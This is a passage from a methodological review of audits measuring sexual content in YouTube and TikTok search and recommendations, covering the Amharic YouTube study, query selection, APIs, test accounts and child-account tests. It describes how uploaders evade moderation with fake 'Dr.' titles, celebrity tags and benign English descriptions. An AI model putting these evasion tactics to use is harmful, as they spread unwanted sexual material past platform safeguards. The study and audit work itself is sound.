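The researchers then opened each sexual video the searches found and recorded the related videos using Tracking Exposed, a tool for auditing platforms. The share they labelled sexual ranged from 16% in Saudi Arabia to 45% in Ethiopia. The rest included talk shows, politics, lessons and religious songs. For a video from one verified channel, every recommendation was another sexual video from the same channel.

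Some recommended videos were much worse than the narrated stories common in search. They included recordings of sexual violence, and one was hidden-camera footage a migrant worker made of her employer abusing her. The researchers also found a violation of YouTube's child-safety rules among the recommendations.

The label "sexual" included videos of animals mating and some educational videos with explicit thumbnails, so the percentages probably overstate the share of recommended videos that broke YouTube's rules.

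This part of the audit measures what YouTube recommends after someone opens a sexual video, perhaps by mistake. A person who clicks on the fifth result for "Doctor" may then see a panel full of similar videos. But it doesn't test what happened to the two women, who got sexual videos after watching harmless ones. To test that, the researchers would have had to start from talk shows or sermons. A system that relies on what people watch together would naturally recommend more sexual videos beside a sexual one, so this result is weaker evidence of YouTube's failings than the search results are. It is still hard to excuse, because YouTube says it aims to keep racy videos out of recommendations.

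### Who posted them

The sexual videos came from 131 channels. Searches led to 30 of these and recommendations to 110, with nine in both groups. (The researchers report collecting detailed information on 120 channels and don't explain the gap.)

All the sexual videos in the search results therefore came from 30 channels, 25 of which posted only Ethiopian content in Amharic. So a small group of uploaders can get sexual videos into the results for more than half of the queries on a list like this one. YouTube could have cleared all these videos from the results by acting on those 30 channels, although other uploaders might have taken their place.

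The channels found through recommendations were more mixed, and only 53 of the 110 were Ethiopian channels posting in Amharic. This makes some of the headline figures easy to misread. For example, 34 of the 131 channels were verified, meaning that YouTube had placed a check mark beside their names. But one of the 131 had 28 billion views, and the data also include a channel with 36 million subscribers. Channels that large are probably international ones rather than Amharic pornographers. The paper doesn't say how many of the 34 verified channels were Amharic, but at least one of them posted only sexual videos in Amharic and had 169,000 subscribers and over 23 million views.

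Of the 90 channels that listed a location, 35 listed the United States, 11 the United Kingdom and none Ethiopia. Many of the 90 were not Ethiopian channels, but people in Ethiopia may still have posted some of the videos, because uploaders choose the location they display. In their later study of health searches, Nigatu and colleagues found that all nine Amharic channels that disclosed a location listed the United States, even where there was evidence that the creator lived in Ethiopia.

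The Amharic channels used several methods to attract viewers and avoid moderation. Some uploaders called themselves "Dr." and promised health and lifestyle advice. Some tagged their videos with the names of celebrities and famous television shows, much as Elsagate uploaders had done with cartoon characters. Others wrote a harmless description in English and an explicit one in Amharic, or put sexual speech over an innocent picture. Channels also mentioned one another and gave contact details for other services.

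Uploaders may have chosen the false medical titles to match searches for doctors and to make the videos look like health education, which YouTube allows. One channel with such titles carried an English notice that its videos were for educational purposes only. The harmless English descriptions suggest that uploaders expect YouTube to check English more carefully than Amharic. They could be wrong, and the English text might instead be there to attract more searches.

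### People who believed the doctor

The 406 comments came from three popular videos on one channel, so they can't represent viewers of sexual videos in general. The researchers could read 371 of them.

Several commenters addressed the uploader as "doctor", although the researchers found no clear evidence of a medical qualification beyond the channel's own description. Some critics accepted the title and complained that doctors shouldn't behave like this, while other commenters asked whether the uploader was really a doctor. About 5% of the comments explicitly opposed the content, often on religious or cultural grounds or because children might see it. One commenter, who gave their age as 16, described how the video had affected their thinking about intimacy.

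About 7% of the comments disclosed a location, and around half of those locations were in the Middle East. Some usernames and comments included phrases that migrant domestic workers use to identify themselves online. Some commenters asked for prayers that they would get back to their country.

One comment described a real medical condition and asked for advice, but Nigatu and Raji don't say that a migrant worker wrote it. They point out that migrant workers may lack access to healthcare and might turn to videos like the fake doctor's instead, exposing private medical details in public. That would be a reasonable concern even without a confirmed case, but the evidence for it here is one request for advice and perhaps 15 comments from the Middle East.

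The comments also carried risks. They included ethnic slurs and threats of sexual violence, and one person left a phone number and offered abortion pills to women in a particular city.

### How far the findings reach

Nigatu and Raji say that they make no claim about how prevalent these videos are in low-resourced languages. They wanted to understand the material that their participants had described, and they built the query list partly from tags on sexual videos, which would tend to raise the share of queries with a sexual result. The finding applies only to the 61 queries in the audit, so "more than half of Amharic searches return sexual videos" is a misquotation.

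They also didn't compare Amharic with any other language, which weakens their argument more than their data. They attribute the exposure to poor enforcement and weak language technology, while allowing that other factors may contribute. Without the same searches in English or Spanish, nobody can tell how much of the problem is specific to Amharic. The women's complaints and the uploaders' harmless English descriptions do suggest that language plays a part. But about half of the channels found through recommendations were not Ethiopian channels posting in Amharic, so YouTube was evidently failing to deal with some sexual videos in other languages too.

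The researchers acknowledge that they interviewed only educated women and that Amharic is one of over 80 languages in Ethiopia. Nigatu, the only Amharic speaker among them, did the labelling alone, so there is no measure of how often a second Amharic speaker would have disagreed with her. The lack of a second labeller matters little for a video with a pornographic title, but more for frank advice about sex, because YouTube's rules on such advice depend on its purpose.

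YouTube doesn't appear to have responded to the study publicly, and nobody appears to have repeated it. *Auditing YouTube Content Moderation in Low Resource Language Settings* (Nigatu and Raji, 2023) presented early findings at a workshop on online abuse. *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content* later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with the same 15 interviews. Both report the same study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The health study by Nigatu and colleagues is the closest to a follow-up, but its queries were all about medical conditions.

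Repeating the audit exactly would be difficult because the researchers didn't release their data, and they replaced celebrities' names in the published query list to avoid linking those people with sexual material. YouTube's API also returns inconsistent results. For *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina ran eleven queries every week for six months and found that identical queries returned different sets of videos over time. Many videos became impossible to find through the API within 20 to 60 days of publication, even though they were still on the site. If a new audit found fewer sexual videos, researchers would have to work out whether YouTube had removed some or the API had stopped returning them.

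## Choosing the queries and the starting videos

Anyone repeating the Amharic study would first have to choose which queries to type, and that choice limits what the results can mean. On the same day, one list of queries could make sexual videos look rare on YouTube and another could make them look common. Auditors who study recommendations must similarly choose which videos to open first.

### Where queries come from

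A list of top searches is usually the best evidence an outsider can get of what large numbers of people type. Nigatu and Raji used a published ranking of the most common YouTube searches in Ethiopia in 2022. If one of those searches returns sexual videos, many people have probably seen them. But a short ranking leaves out rarer queries, which are the most likely to run out of relevant videos. A national ranking also includes searches in other languages and leaves out searches by Amharic speakers abroad.

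An auditor can extend the list of queries by typing a neutral word and copying the searches the platform suggests. Chonka, Diepeveen and Haile (2020), in *Algorithmic power and East African languages*, tried this with 11 Amharic words in Google's search box, using a private browser while signed out. Most of the suggestions for "woman" and "women" were sexual, as were some of those for "man" and "men". Suggestions for words such as "teachers" and "corona" were less troubling.

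An auditor who wants benign queries would have to remove the sexual suggestions. The remaining suggestions still wouldn't show exactly what people type, because the platform filters them and because suggestions themselves prompt extra searches. Chonka and colleagues also compared Somali suggestions in Britain and Somalia and noticed no significant differences, so a list built from suggestions may reflect emigrants' searches as much as those of people in Somalia.

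A topic list doesn't depend on the platform. Nigatu and colleagues chose their 35 health conditions using information from health authorities, including the World Health Organization and Ethiopia's Ministry of Health. They did not use earlier search results, so the sexual advice that came up for "HPV" is stronger evidence about ordinary searches than a hit from a list built around sexual videos.

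A topic list based on officials' priorities may not match what people search for or how they search for it. *Using Search Queries to Understand Health Information Needs in Africa* (2018) warns that people with some illnesses, such as respiratory infections, commonly search for symptoms instead of the disease's name. These illnesses can also have several common names in different languages. Nigatu and colleagues did include questions about the symptoms of each disease, but someone with a cough and no diagnosis wouldn't know which disease to ask about.

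Users' complaints are another source of queries, useful for finding cases but not for measuring how common they are. The women in the Amharic interviews named searches for films, music and literature, which an auditor might not have thought to try.

### From "black girls" to "Habesha women"

The best-known query in this field, "black girls", came from a researcher's own experience. In 2010 Safiya Noble, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, searched Google for the phrase to help her nieces and stepdaughter with schoolwork. The first result was a pornographic site, as she recalls in The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?* She kept repeating the search, and in September 2011 a pornographic site still came first. The results below it included more pornographic sites and a rock band of white British men called Black Girls. Only one of the ten results on the first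 page was an organisation that aimed to empower black girls.

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Noble describes running the search for "black girls" again while a group of girls waited nearby, and checking the page before she let them see it. She had already brought the finding to a general audience in *Missed Connections* (2012), and the search results changed soon afterwards.

Noble also told her students to try the search themselves, and they found that "white girls" gave much tamer results. Comparing two queries that differ by one word gives better evidence of unequal treatment than a single shocking page does.

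The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology, extended this comparison to eight phrases. It combined "girls" and "boys" with Black, Latina or Latino, Asian and White, and entered each phrase into Google's Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms to advertisers. "Black girls" produced 435 suggestions, of which Google's filter marked 203, or 47%, as adult. Many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. The suggestions for the Latina, Latino and Asian phrases were mostly pornographic too, but the tool returned no suggestions at all for the two White phrases.

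Google removed the terms and said its filter had not worked as intended. It didn't explain why the White phrases had returned nothing. Perhaps it had already blocked them, as it seems to have blocked the other six after The Markup got in touch. The test measured what Google suggested to advertisers, whereas by 2020 an ordinary search for "Black girls" led to non-profit groups such as Black Girls Code.

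That repair shows why reusing queries from earlier audits can be a problem: companies fix the results for well-known queries. In 2022 Google told Reuters that new language software had reduced sexual results by 30% for queries of this kind, according to Business Standard. One of Google's examples was "college dorm room". An auditor who copies an old list of English queries may therefore be testing Google's repairs.

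But a fix in one language may not carry over to another. Search Engine Journal reported in 2019 that Google had changed its results for "lesbienne", the French word for lesbian, to stop pornography from dominating them. Google said the English word had not had the problem. So Nigatu and Raji had good reason to adapt Noble's older query about black women into one about "Habesha women". The adapted query still isn't a random choice, because Noble's searches became famous for their bad results.

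### How the Amharic list grew

Nigatu and Raji began with the top searches and the adapted queries. A first run returned sexual videos for several popular benign queries, including the names of famous children's shows. They then added harmless tags from sexual videos to the list of queries. They stopped at what they call "theoretical saturation", a term from interview research for the point at which more material adds nothing new.

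This snowball method, in which each find leads to the next search, finds cases of borrowed names efficiently, but it selects queries based on the outcome the audit is trying to measure. If a sexual video carries a singer's name as a tag, a search for that singer is more likely than most searches to return a sexual video.

Suppose an auditor draws 20 ordinary queries at random, and two of them return a sexual video. The auditor then adds 11 queries, each a harmless tag found on sexual videos, and ten of these tags also return one. The query rate, meaning the share of queries that return at least one sexual video, rises from 10% to 39% although nothing on the platform has changed.

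| Source of the invented queries | Queries | With a sexual video | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Copied from tags on sexual videos | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Both together | 31 | 12 | 39% |

The added tags probably raised Nigatu and Raji's figure of 19 out of 31 Latin-script queries in the same way. Nigatu and Raji don't give separate figures for each source, so readers can't work out by how much. But the first run shows that the problem existed before they added any tags.

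The added queries may also be representative of what people see. Uploaders choose names that many people search for, so in the invented example the 11 tags could account for more real exposure than the 20 random queries. Checking this would require search volumes, which outsiders seldom have. An auditor can settle the first list before running any searches, note where each later query came from, and report the two groups separately.

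### Opening a sexual video or a harmless one

The choice of starting video, which an auditor opens to record what the platform recommends next, raises the same issue. Starting from a sexual video measures how much more sexual material the related-video panel offers to someone who has already opened some, while starting from a benign video measures how often the panel introduces sexual material to someone who was watching something else. Nigatu and Raji opened only sexual videos, so they measured the first.

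The most widely reported study of this kind contained some of both. In 2019 Jonas Kaiser, Yasodora Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch were mapping Brazilian YouTube for a project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) explain in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* that they started with 451 channels, made up of political channels, conspiracy-theory channels and the 250 most popular channels. They then added the channels that the owners of these promoted, which brought the list to 1,851. From there, a program followed YouTube's "related channels" for five steps, which produced a network of 12,341 channels.

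The researchers examined about 3,000 of these and found a cluster of around 50 sexually suggestive channels. They took the cluster's most-viewed recent videos and collected the top 20 recommendations for each. Some recommendations led to more videos of adults, and others led to channels that showed small children. *The New York Times* reported the findings that June. According to The Week's summary of that report, *YouTube's algorithm reportedly led users from sexual content to videos*, the people in the recommended videos became progressively younger, and some of the videos of children were families' innocent home movies.

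This second stage shows where the panel led from sexually suggestive videos. The first stage comes closer to testing whether recommendations lead from other videos to sexual ones, and its result was milder. Chains of recommendations from more than half of the channels could reach the sexual cluster, but most of those channels were over ten jumps away. Few viewers would follow such a chain by accident. If every channel recommended five others and a viewer clicked at random, the chance of following any particular ten-step route would be about one in ten million, though there may be many routes. The program also only mapped the links, so its results can't be used to tell how many people followed them.

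YouTube replied in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news reports, broke no rules and were "innocently posted". It said it had limited recommendations of tens of millions of videos that showed minors in risky situations. But it told the *Times* that it would not stop recommending videos of minors altogether, because that would hurt creators. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch disagreed with YouTube, writing that some of the videos they saw certainly broke its rules.

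YouTube also removed the "related channels" feature while the *Times* was asking for comment, saying that few people used it. The researchers could not continue their work, but they would have discouraged others from repeating it anyway because it led to videos that exploited children.

Leaks deserve more attention than they get because most viewing presumably starts with a harmless video. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 videos people open are sexual and that each video comes with 20 recommendations. If 45% of the recommendations beside the sexual videos are also sexual, as in the Amharic audit's results for Ethiopia, those ten videos produce 90 sexual recommendations. If only 1% of the recommendations beside the other 990 are sexual, those videos produce 198. All of these numbers except the 45% are invented, but they show how a small leak could expose more people than a panel full of sexual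 videos that few people reach.

To measure leaks, an auditor could start from the harmless results of benign queries, such as the talk shows that came up under "Doctor". Some auditors start from toddlers' videos instead. The sample should include obscure videos as well as popular ones, because Meta's related videos were much less relevant when few people had watched the starting video. A leak of 1% means one sexual video in 100 recommendations, so the auditor needs many more harmless starting videos than sexual ones to measure it well.

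### Would speakers expect sexual results?

A platform could respond to any of these audits by saying that the queries weren't benign. Auditors can test this by asking several native speakers, before running the search, whether they would expect sexual results from those words. People who know only a translation can't judge this. Chonka and colleagues found that seven of the eight suggestions for the Amharic word for "prosperity" concerned Ethiopia's ruling party, the Prosperity Party. An auditor relying on a dictionary might not know of that association.

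The question should also be worded to ask what a person who typed the words would want to find, rather than what they would expect. Someone who has seen many bad results may expect pornography from an innocent search, much as Noble did by the time she was checking the page before the girls could see it. For "HPV", the answer might include frank medical videos about sex, but not videos meant to arouse.

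Some queries are ambiguous because the word has both an innocent and a sexual meaning, or because it is broad. The sexual suggestions for the Amharic word for "woman" imply that some people who start with that word want sexual material, but a person who types only that word hasn't asked for it. Google's approach to "lesbienne" seems reasonable here. If a word has a non-pornographic meaning, that meaning should come first. An auditor can keep ambiguous queries but should report them separately from the names of children's shows, which leave less room for argument. If the speakers disagree about a query, it belongs with the ambiguous ones.

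Spelling variants pass this test easily, but they can distort the count. If each of four spellings of a singer's name has a 10% chance of returning a sexual video, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. An auditor who counts the name as a failure when any spelling returns a sexual video will therefore report more than three times the rate for a single spelling. Counting each spelling as a separate query avoids that, but gives more weight to names that people spell in many ways. An auditor could choose one main spelling for each name by a fixed rule, such as the first one YouTube suggests, and use it for the headline rate. The other spellings still need testing, because their results may be worse.

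## Collecting what the platform shows

After choosing the queries, an auditor has to decide how to run them. The platform's official API is the easiest way, but it may not return what a person would see on the website. A script that loads the page comes closer to what a person would see, a test account can add a viewing history, and volunteers can report what happened when they used the site. Results for the same query can differ between these methods, and even between two runs of the same method a few minutes apart.

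### The official API

A program can make 100 searches a day through YouTube's API and get up to 50 results from each, according to *Search*, Google's reference page for the API's search function. At that rate, running Nigatu and Raji's 61 queries once in each of five countries would take 305 searches, or four days. YouTube gives approved academics a larger allowance.

Some of the API's default settings can distort an audit. Unless a program specifies otherwise, the API returns five results instead of 50 and mixes channels and playlists with the videos. Nigatu and Raji also supplied a latitude and longitude for each country, but these select videos that uploaders have tagged with a nearby place and don't simulate a viewer there.

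Safe search has three levels. "None" turns the filter off, "strict" tries to exclude all restricted content, and "moderate", the default, removes or demotes some of it. Google doesn't specify how much content "moderate" affects, or which level matches the ordinary website. An auditor who keeps the default therefore counts only the sexual videos that got past a filter. Running every query once with "none" and once with "moderate" would show how much the filter changes the results.

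The API once let programs retrieve videos related to a given video, but Google withdrew that option in August 2023. Auditors now have to load the video's page and copy the related-video panel.

The search function also has problems that no setting can fix. To test it, Rieder and colleagues searched each day's uploads separately, asking for up to 500 videos per day from October 2023 onwards. They ranked the results by relevance, which is the default, and again by date. They then checked whether the words of the query appeared in each video's title, description or tags. The table gives the share of videos that passed this check for six of their eleven queries. (Mukbang videos show people eating large meals.)

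| Query | Ranked by relevance | Ranked by date |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament election | 17.2% | 57.6% |
| Obesity | 33.1% | 77.3% |
| Angela Merkel | 33.6% | 82.5% |
| Eurovision | 53.8% | 95.3% |
| Mukbang | 82.3% | 95.3% |
| Andrew Tate | 91.9% | 96.6% |

Rieder and colleagues generally recommend filtering out off-topic videos, which are a nuisance to someone studying an election. An auditor looking for sexual videos should keep them all, because a video unrelated to the query may be what the auditor is trying to find. A keyword filter would also wrongly pass a sexual video tagged with the name of a children's show. Ranking by relevance suits this kind of audit better than ranking by date, despite the lower percentages, because it is also the default on YouTube's website and app.

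Videos also became harder to find as they aged. For "Ukraine war" and "Mukbang", the API returned around 450 videos for each of the 20 days before the search, around 130 for each of the 40 days before those, and about 20 or fewer for each earlier day. The day after the European Parliament election of June 2024, a search for the past month's videos about it returned 8,354. The same search returned 3,035 five weeks later and 635 after ten weeks. Popular videos dropped out of the results too. Of the ten most viewed in the first search, nine still came up five weeks later but only five of them came up after that, although all ten were still on YouTube.

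Rieder and colleagues think these gaps may matter less for studies of what YouTube serves at one moment. That seems right, because an audit of the top 50 results doesn't need every video on a subject. But those 50 must resemble what people see, and the tests didn't check this, because they compared the API's results with one another and not with the website's. If a video later disappears from the search results, an auditor who saved its identifier can check whether it is still on YouTube, because the API returns the details of any public video requested by identifier.

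### Loading the page as a signed-out visitor

A script can also open YouTube in an ordinary browser, enter the query, scroll until enough results have loaded, and save the page. The auditor starts each query in a new private window, as in the Amharic audit. A private window doesn't hide the computer's internet address, so YouTube can still estimate where the visitor is.

The saved page contains things that an API search leaves out, such as suggested searches and the "People also watched" box where Nigatu and Raji found a sexual video. The script can also take a screenshot to record how prominent each thumbnail was and whether YouTube had blurred it. It can also open a starting video and copy the related-video panel.

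A signed-out browser simulates a new user. YouTube does not show age-restricted videos to signed-out visitors, so this method will miss some of the milder sexual material that a signed-in adult could see. Any sexual video that does appear is one that YouTube had neither removed nor age-restricted, which makes the finding harder to excuse.

These scripts need maintenance because they find results by their position or label in the page's code, and a redesign can break them without warning. The platform may also block a visitor that behaves like a program. Rieder and colleagues add that scraping can put researchers in a legal grey zone.

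Failed page loads can go unnoticed and distort the results. Suppose a script loads 60 pages, the platform blocks ten of them, which come back empty, and 15 of the other 50 contain a sexual video. The query rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Counting the empty pages as clean would lower it to 25%. Recording how many results each page returned, and repeating any search that returned too few, prevents this mistake.

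### Accounts with a viewing history

To find out whether a person's age, gender, location or past viewing changes the results, an auditor needs accounts that differ in those respects. *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020) describes an audit of this kind, run on YouTube in 2019 with more than 150 Google accounts. The audit covered conspiracy theories, but the same design would work for sexual videos.

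One audit covered five topics: the 9/11 attacks, chemtrails, the flat earth, the moon landings and vaccines. Its first test used eight new accounts, one for each combination of four age groups and two genders. Every account ran the same 49 queries from the same place, and a script saved the top 20 results. A separate test compared US states where people often searched for a topic with states where they rarely did.

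In the other tests, each account first built up a watch history by playing 20 popular videos on one topic from start to finish. Some accounts watched only videos that promoted the conspiracy theory, others only neutral videos, and others only videos that debunked it. After each video, the script recorded the "Up Next" video and the top five recommendations. The accounts ran the searches after the last video.

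Age, gender and location made no significant difference to how much misinformation the new accounts found by searching. Viewing history changed the recommendations on all five topics. Accounts that had watched 9/11 conspiracy videos were recommended more misinformation than other accounts, while those that had watched anti-vaccine videos were recommended less. Hussein and colleagues attribute the vaccine result to YouTube's efforts to stop recommending such videos. They describe vaccines as the only topic where watching misinformation did not lead to more of it, but accounts that had watched flat-earth videos also got less misinformation in their top five recommendations.

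Viewing history affected search results on only one topic. Searches from accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos returned more of them, but the effect was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the highest-ranked results. Like the later election audit by Juneja and others, this study suggests that viewing history affects search results much less than it affects recommendations. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who audits searches from a signed-out browser.

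These findings are seven years old, and the one about age may not apply to sexual videos. YouTube has no rule that hides conspiracy videos from teenagers, but it withholds age-restricted videos from anyone under 18. An account set to a child's age should therefore get different results if the restriction works.

Collecting results through accounts is slow. The researchers created each account by hand, with a recovery email address and phone verification. They also left 20 minutes between searches, because earlier work on Google had found that a search could affect another made less than 11 minutes later. With those gaps, 49 queries take over 16 hours. The watch histories were also artificial, since few people watch 20 videos in a row that all take the same side on the moon landings.

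### Steering a feed automatically

A TikTok feed has no query, so the auditor has to influence it through actions such as liking and skipping. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed a program that would learn by trial and error which actions steer the feed towards a chosen kind of video. Software scores each video from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a topic and from 0 to 1 for how negative its mood is. After each action, the program receives a reward based on the next video:

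R = 1 − d / √2

Here d is the distance between the video's two scores and the target's, and √2 is the largest distance possible. If the target is 1 for both, a video that scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for mood is about 0.45 away and gets a reward of 0.68. For each situation, the program keeps a running estimate of the reward from watching, liking, bookmarking, reposting or skipping. Over thousands of videos, it should learn to prefer the actions that bring the highest reward.

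The researchers never ran the learning program in full on TikTok. At 30 seconds per video, 1,000 videos take about eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped an account because it suspected a bot or too much use. New accounts also needed two to four days of ordinary use before TikTok enabled features such as liking. In the live tests, the program therefore followed a fixed rule. It liked a video if the software rated it close enough to the target and skipped it otherwise. Each run lasted at least 100 videos and continued until the program had liked four of the last ten. The program then skipped 50 more videos. For comparison, one account scrolled through 200 videos without liking any.

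After about 100 videos, the account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as the comparison account, and the one that liked sports videos had received twice as many of those. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no clear difference, but liking sad videos about mental health doubled their number, and by the end of the run that account had received three times as many as the comparison account.

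TikTok kept showing pet and sports videos at about the same rate while the program skipped all 50 videos. If the same is true of sexual videos, skipping them quickly, as one of the Amharic-speaking women did on YouTube, may not get rid of them soon. But this is a guess based on two accounts and two harmless topics, and a person who skips only the sexual videos gives TikTok a clearer signal than a program that skips everything.

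The results have two other weaknesses. The same software chose which videos to like and counted how many were on target, so any type of video it consistently mistook for on-target would get likes, become more common in the feed and count as a success. In a check on 126 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, the software was right about the topic 81% of the time. Le and colleagues also had only one comparison account, so readers can't tell how much two untouched feeds would have differed.

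None of the runs targeted sexual content. A run that did would measure how easily people who want such videos can find them. To study unwanted exposure, an auditor could steer an account towards cookery or football and count the sexual videos that still appear.

### Volunteers who share what they saw

Researchers need data from real users to learn what happened to them, because test accounts show only what could happen. The largest such project on YouTube is *YouTube Regrets* (2021), by Mozilla, the non-profit foundation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla offered volunteers a browser extension with a button for reporting any video they regretted watching, and let them decide what counted as a regret. They could also send up to five YouTube pages that had led them to the video. The extension counted how many videos each volunteer watched without recording which ones, so Mozilla could calculate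 the rate of reported regrets per video watched.

Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed the extension. Only 1,662 of them sent reports, 3,362 in total. Mozilla excluded two people who had sent 231 and 109 reports, because the next most active volunteer had sent only 65.

Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reports and concluded that, under YouTube's own rules, about 12% of the reported videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. *YouTube Pişmanlıkları* (Geurkink and McCrosky, 2023), an unofficial Turkish translation of the report, breaks this group down by category. Nudity and sexual content made up 6.9%, compared with 20% for misinformation and 14.6% for violent or graphic videos. Child safety made up another 6.2%. All the percentages fit a total of 130 videos, which would mean nine for nudity and sexual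 content and about eight for child safety.

Volunteers may have seen more sexual videos than the nine they reported in nearly a year of viewing, because the extension recorded only what they watched and chose to report. It would have missed a sexual thumbnail that a woman scrolled past while searching for a hymn. Some volunteers may also have been too embarrassed to report a sexual video, even anonymously. The browser extension also couldn't record what people saw in YouTube's phone app.

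Mozilla's volunteers reported regretting 11.0 of every 10,000 videos they watched in countries where English is the main language and 17.5 in other countries, about 60% more. Brazil, Germany and France had the highest rates, at over 20 per 10,000. Volunteers also reported recommended videos more often than videos they had searched for, at 13.9 per 10,000 against 9.6. Among the reported recommendations for which Mozilla had a record of what the volunteer had watched before, 43.3% were unrelated to those earlier videos.

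The gap between countries is consistent with weaker moderation outside English, but it isn't good evidence about sexual videos because it covers regrets of every kind, including many about the pandemic. Among the videos that the assistants thought unfit, 36% of the non-English ones were about the pandemic, compared with 14% of the English ones. Mozilla also sorted volunteers by country, not by the language they watched in, and people who install such an extension in Brazil may differ from those who install it in the United States. Mozilla says cultural differences in reporting could explain part of the gap.

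An audit of sexual videos would work better if volunteers ran an agreed list of queries and let the extension save the whole results page. The audit would then record the videos people scroll past as well as those they watch, and show what long-standing accounts see. Volunteers would have to trust the auditor with more of their data, so fewer might agree to take part.

### Why two identical searches differ

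Two people can type the same words at the same moment and get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. Large platforms use many data centres to answer searches, and these may not all update at the same time. Platforms also run live experiments in which some users get a new version of the ranking and others keep the old one. If the two searches are even a few minutes apart, new uploads and clicks may also have changed the order.

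The API varies in this way too. Rieder and colleagues searched for one day's videos about ChatGPT and got 456. After ten searches in a row, they had 773 different videos. They also repeated the "Mukbang" search a week later, covering the same upload dates, and got only 775 of the original 2,407 videos, along with 1,510 new ones. These were very large searches, so the top 50 for an ordinary query may be more stable. Combining repeated searches helps someone who wants as many videos as possible, but it inflates the query rate, just as combining several spellings does. An auditor should calculate the rate for each run and then average the rates.

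Hussein and colleagues tried to keep such differences small by having their accounts search at the same time, from identical virtual machines with the same version of Firefox. These precautions remove some of the noise, but YouTube could still put one of the accounts into an experiment, and the precautions don't measure how much noise remains.

Paired control accounts can measure the remaining noise. The auditor sets up two accounts with the same stated age, location and history, and has them send the same query at the same moment from identical machines. Any difference between their results is noise, because the auditor gave YouTube no reason to treat them differently. Suppose the two pages typically differ on 4 of 50 results. If an account with a different age differs from them on 5, age might explain one of those videos or none, so the comparison is very weak evidence that age affects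 the results.

Testing more identical pairs makes the judgement firmer. If 12 of 40 identical pairs differ on five or more results, a difference of five is ordinary. But if accounts of different ages differ on an average of five results over hundreds of queries, while identical pairs average four, the extra one may be a real effect of age. The auditor should compare the number of sexual videos in the same way, because two pages can differ on ten results and still contain the same three sexual videos.

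If an account is in one of the platform's live experiments for the whole audit, its results will be unusual every time, so repeating queries doesn't help. Each group should therefore have several accounts. The feeds of identical accounts can also become different over time, so in a feed audit the control accounts should run for as long as the accounts they are compared with.

### The methods compared

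An auditor might run a long list of queries through the API, confirm the worst results on the page itself, and add accounts or volunteers only for questions about particular users.

| Method | What it sees | Whom it represents | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | A ranked list of search results with their metadata | Nobody exactly; perhaps a visitor with no history | The layout of the page, related videos, or whether the website gives the same results |
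| Page loaded while signed out | Search results, suggested searches, thumbnails and related videos | A newcomer in one place | The effect of viewing history, or age-restricted videos |
| Test accounts | Search results, related videos and the feed after chosen behaviour | An invented user with a simple history | How many real people behave that way |
| Volunteers' reports | Videos that people watched and objected to | The people who chose to take part | Videos that people scrolled past or didn't report, or why the platform chose a video |

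## Tests made from a child's position

Several audits use test accounts with a child's age or supposed habits to find out what platforms show to children. The videos they have found range from pornographic films to scenery with a rude song playing over it, and reports often label all of them with a single word such as "harmful" or "inappropriate".

### Seven new TikTok accounts

Global Witness, a UK campaign group, tested TikTok's suggested searches using seven accounts set up in the UK. It gave each account an age of 13, the youngest that TikTok accepts for an ordinary account. According to Nicolaci da Costa's *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*, the researchers used factory-reset phones with no search history and turned on Restricted Mode, a TikTok setting with the same name as YouTube's. TikTok says the setting limits sexually suggestive content,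 among other things.

Three of the seven accounts showed sexualised suggestions the first time the researcher tapped the search bar. The researcher reached pornography on all seven within a few taps. On one account it took two taps, one on the search bar and one on a suggestion, according to WJBC, a US radio station.

The BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* describes search suggestions that appeared under the heading "you may like" before the researchers had typed anything. Some led to videos of women showing their underwear in public or exposing their breasts, and the worst led to films of penetrative sex. Some uploaders had got the pornography past TikTok's moderation by hiding it inside innocent material. The accounts had no past searches for TikTok to draw on, so the suggestions were probably based on other people's searches.

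All seven accounts reached pornography, so this was evidently not a fluke. If they were a random sample of new accounts used in this way, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 59% to 100%. Three of the seven got sexual suggestions at the first tap, which gives an interval of 10% to 82%, too wide to be of much use. Both intervals overstate the precision, because Global Witness ran the accounts in two rounds, months apart.

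The researchers also chose to tap the suggestions. A 13-year-old might do the same out of curiosity or might ignore them. The test therefore measures how few taps it takes to reach pornography, not how many children reach it.

Global Witness says that TikTok's search algorithms "actively push minors towards pornographic content", but all seven test accounts had the same stated age, so they can't show that TikTok pushes minors any harder than adults. Ordinary users of unknown age had also posted screenshots of sexual suggestions and asked how to get rid of them. TikTok may have been making such suggestions to users of all ages, and its protections for teenagers did nothing to stop them. That would still be a serious failure, since Restricted Mode is meant to limit what users see.

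### TikTok's fix and the second round

Global Witness first came across TikTok's sexual search suggestions in April 2025, during work that was not about children. It told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action to resolve the problem. Global Witness tested again in late July and early August with four new accounts, so the other three accounts presumably date from the first round. TikTok suggested sexual searches again, even though new UK child-protection duties had taken effect on 25 July.

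When Global Witness reported this, TikTok said that it had investigated at once, removed videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. It added that it has more than 50 features for the safety and well-being of teenagers and removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone views them. That removal rate is of little use in judging suggested searches, because a suggestion can lead straight to the videos that TikTok missed.

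The second round is good evidence that TikTok's first fix did not solve the problem, but the fix may still have helped. If it had cut a new account's chance of reaching pornography from 100% to 70%, all four new accounts would still have reached it about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Global Witness would have needed dozens of accounts in each round to detect an improvement of that size.

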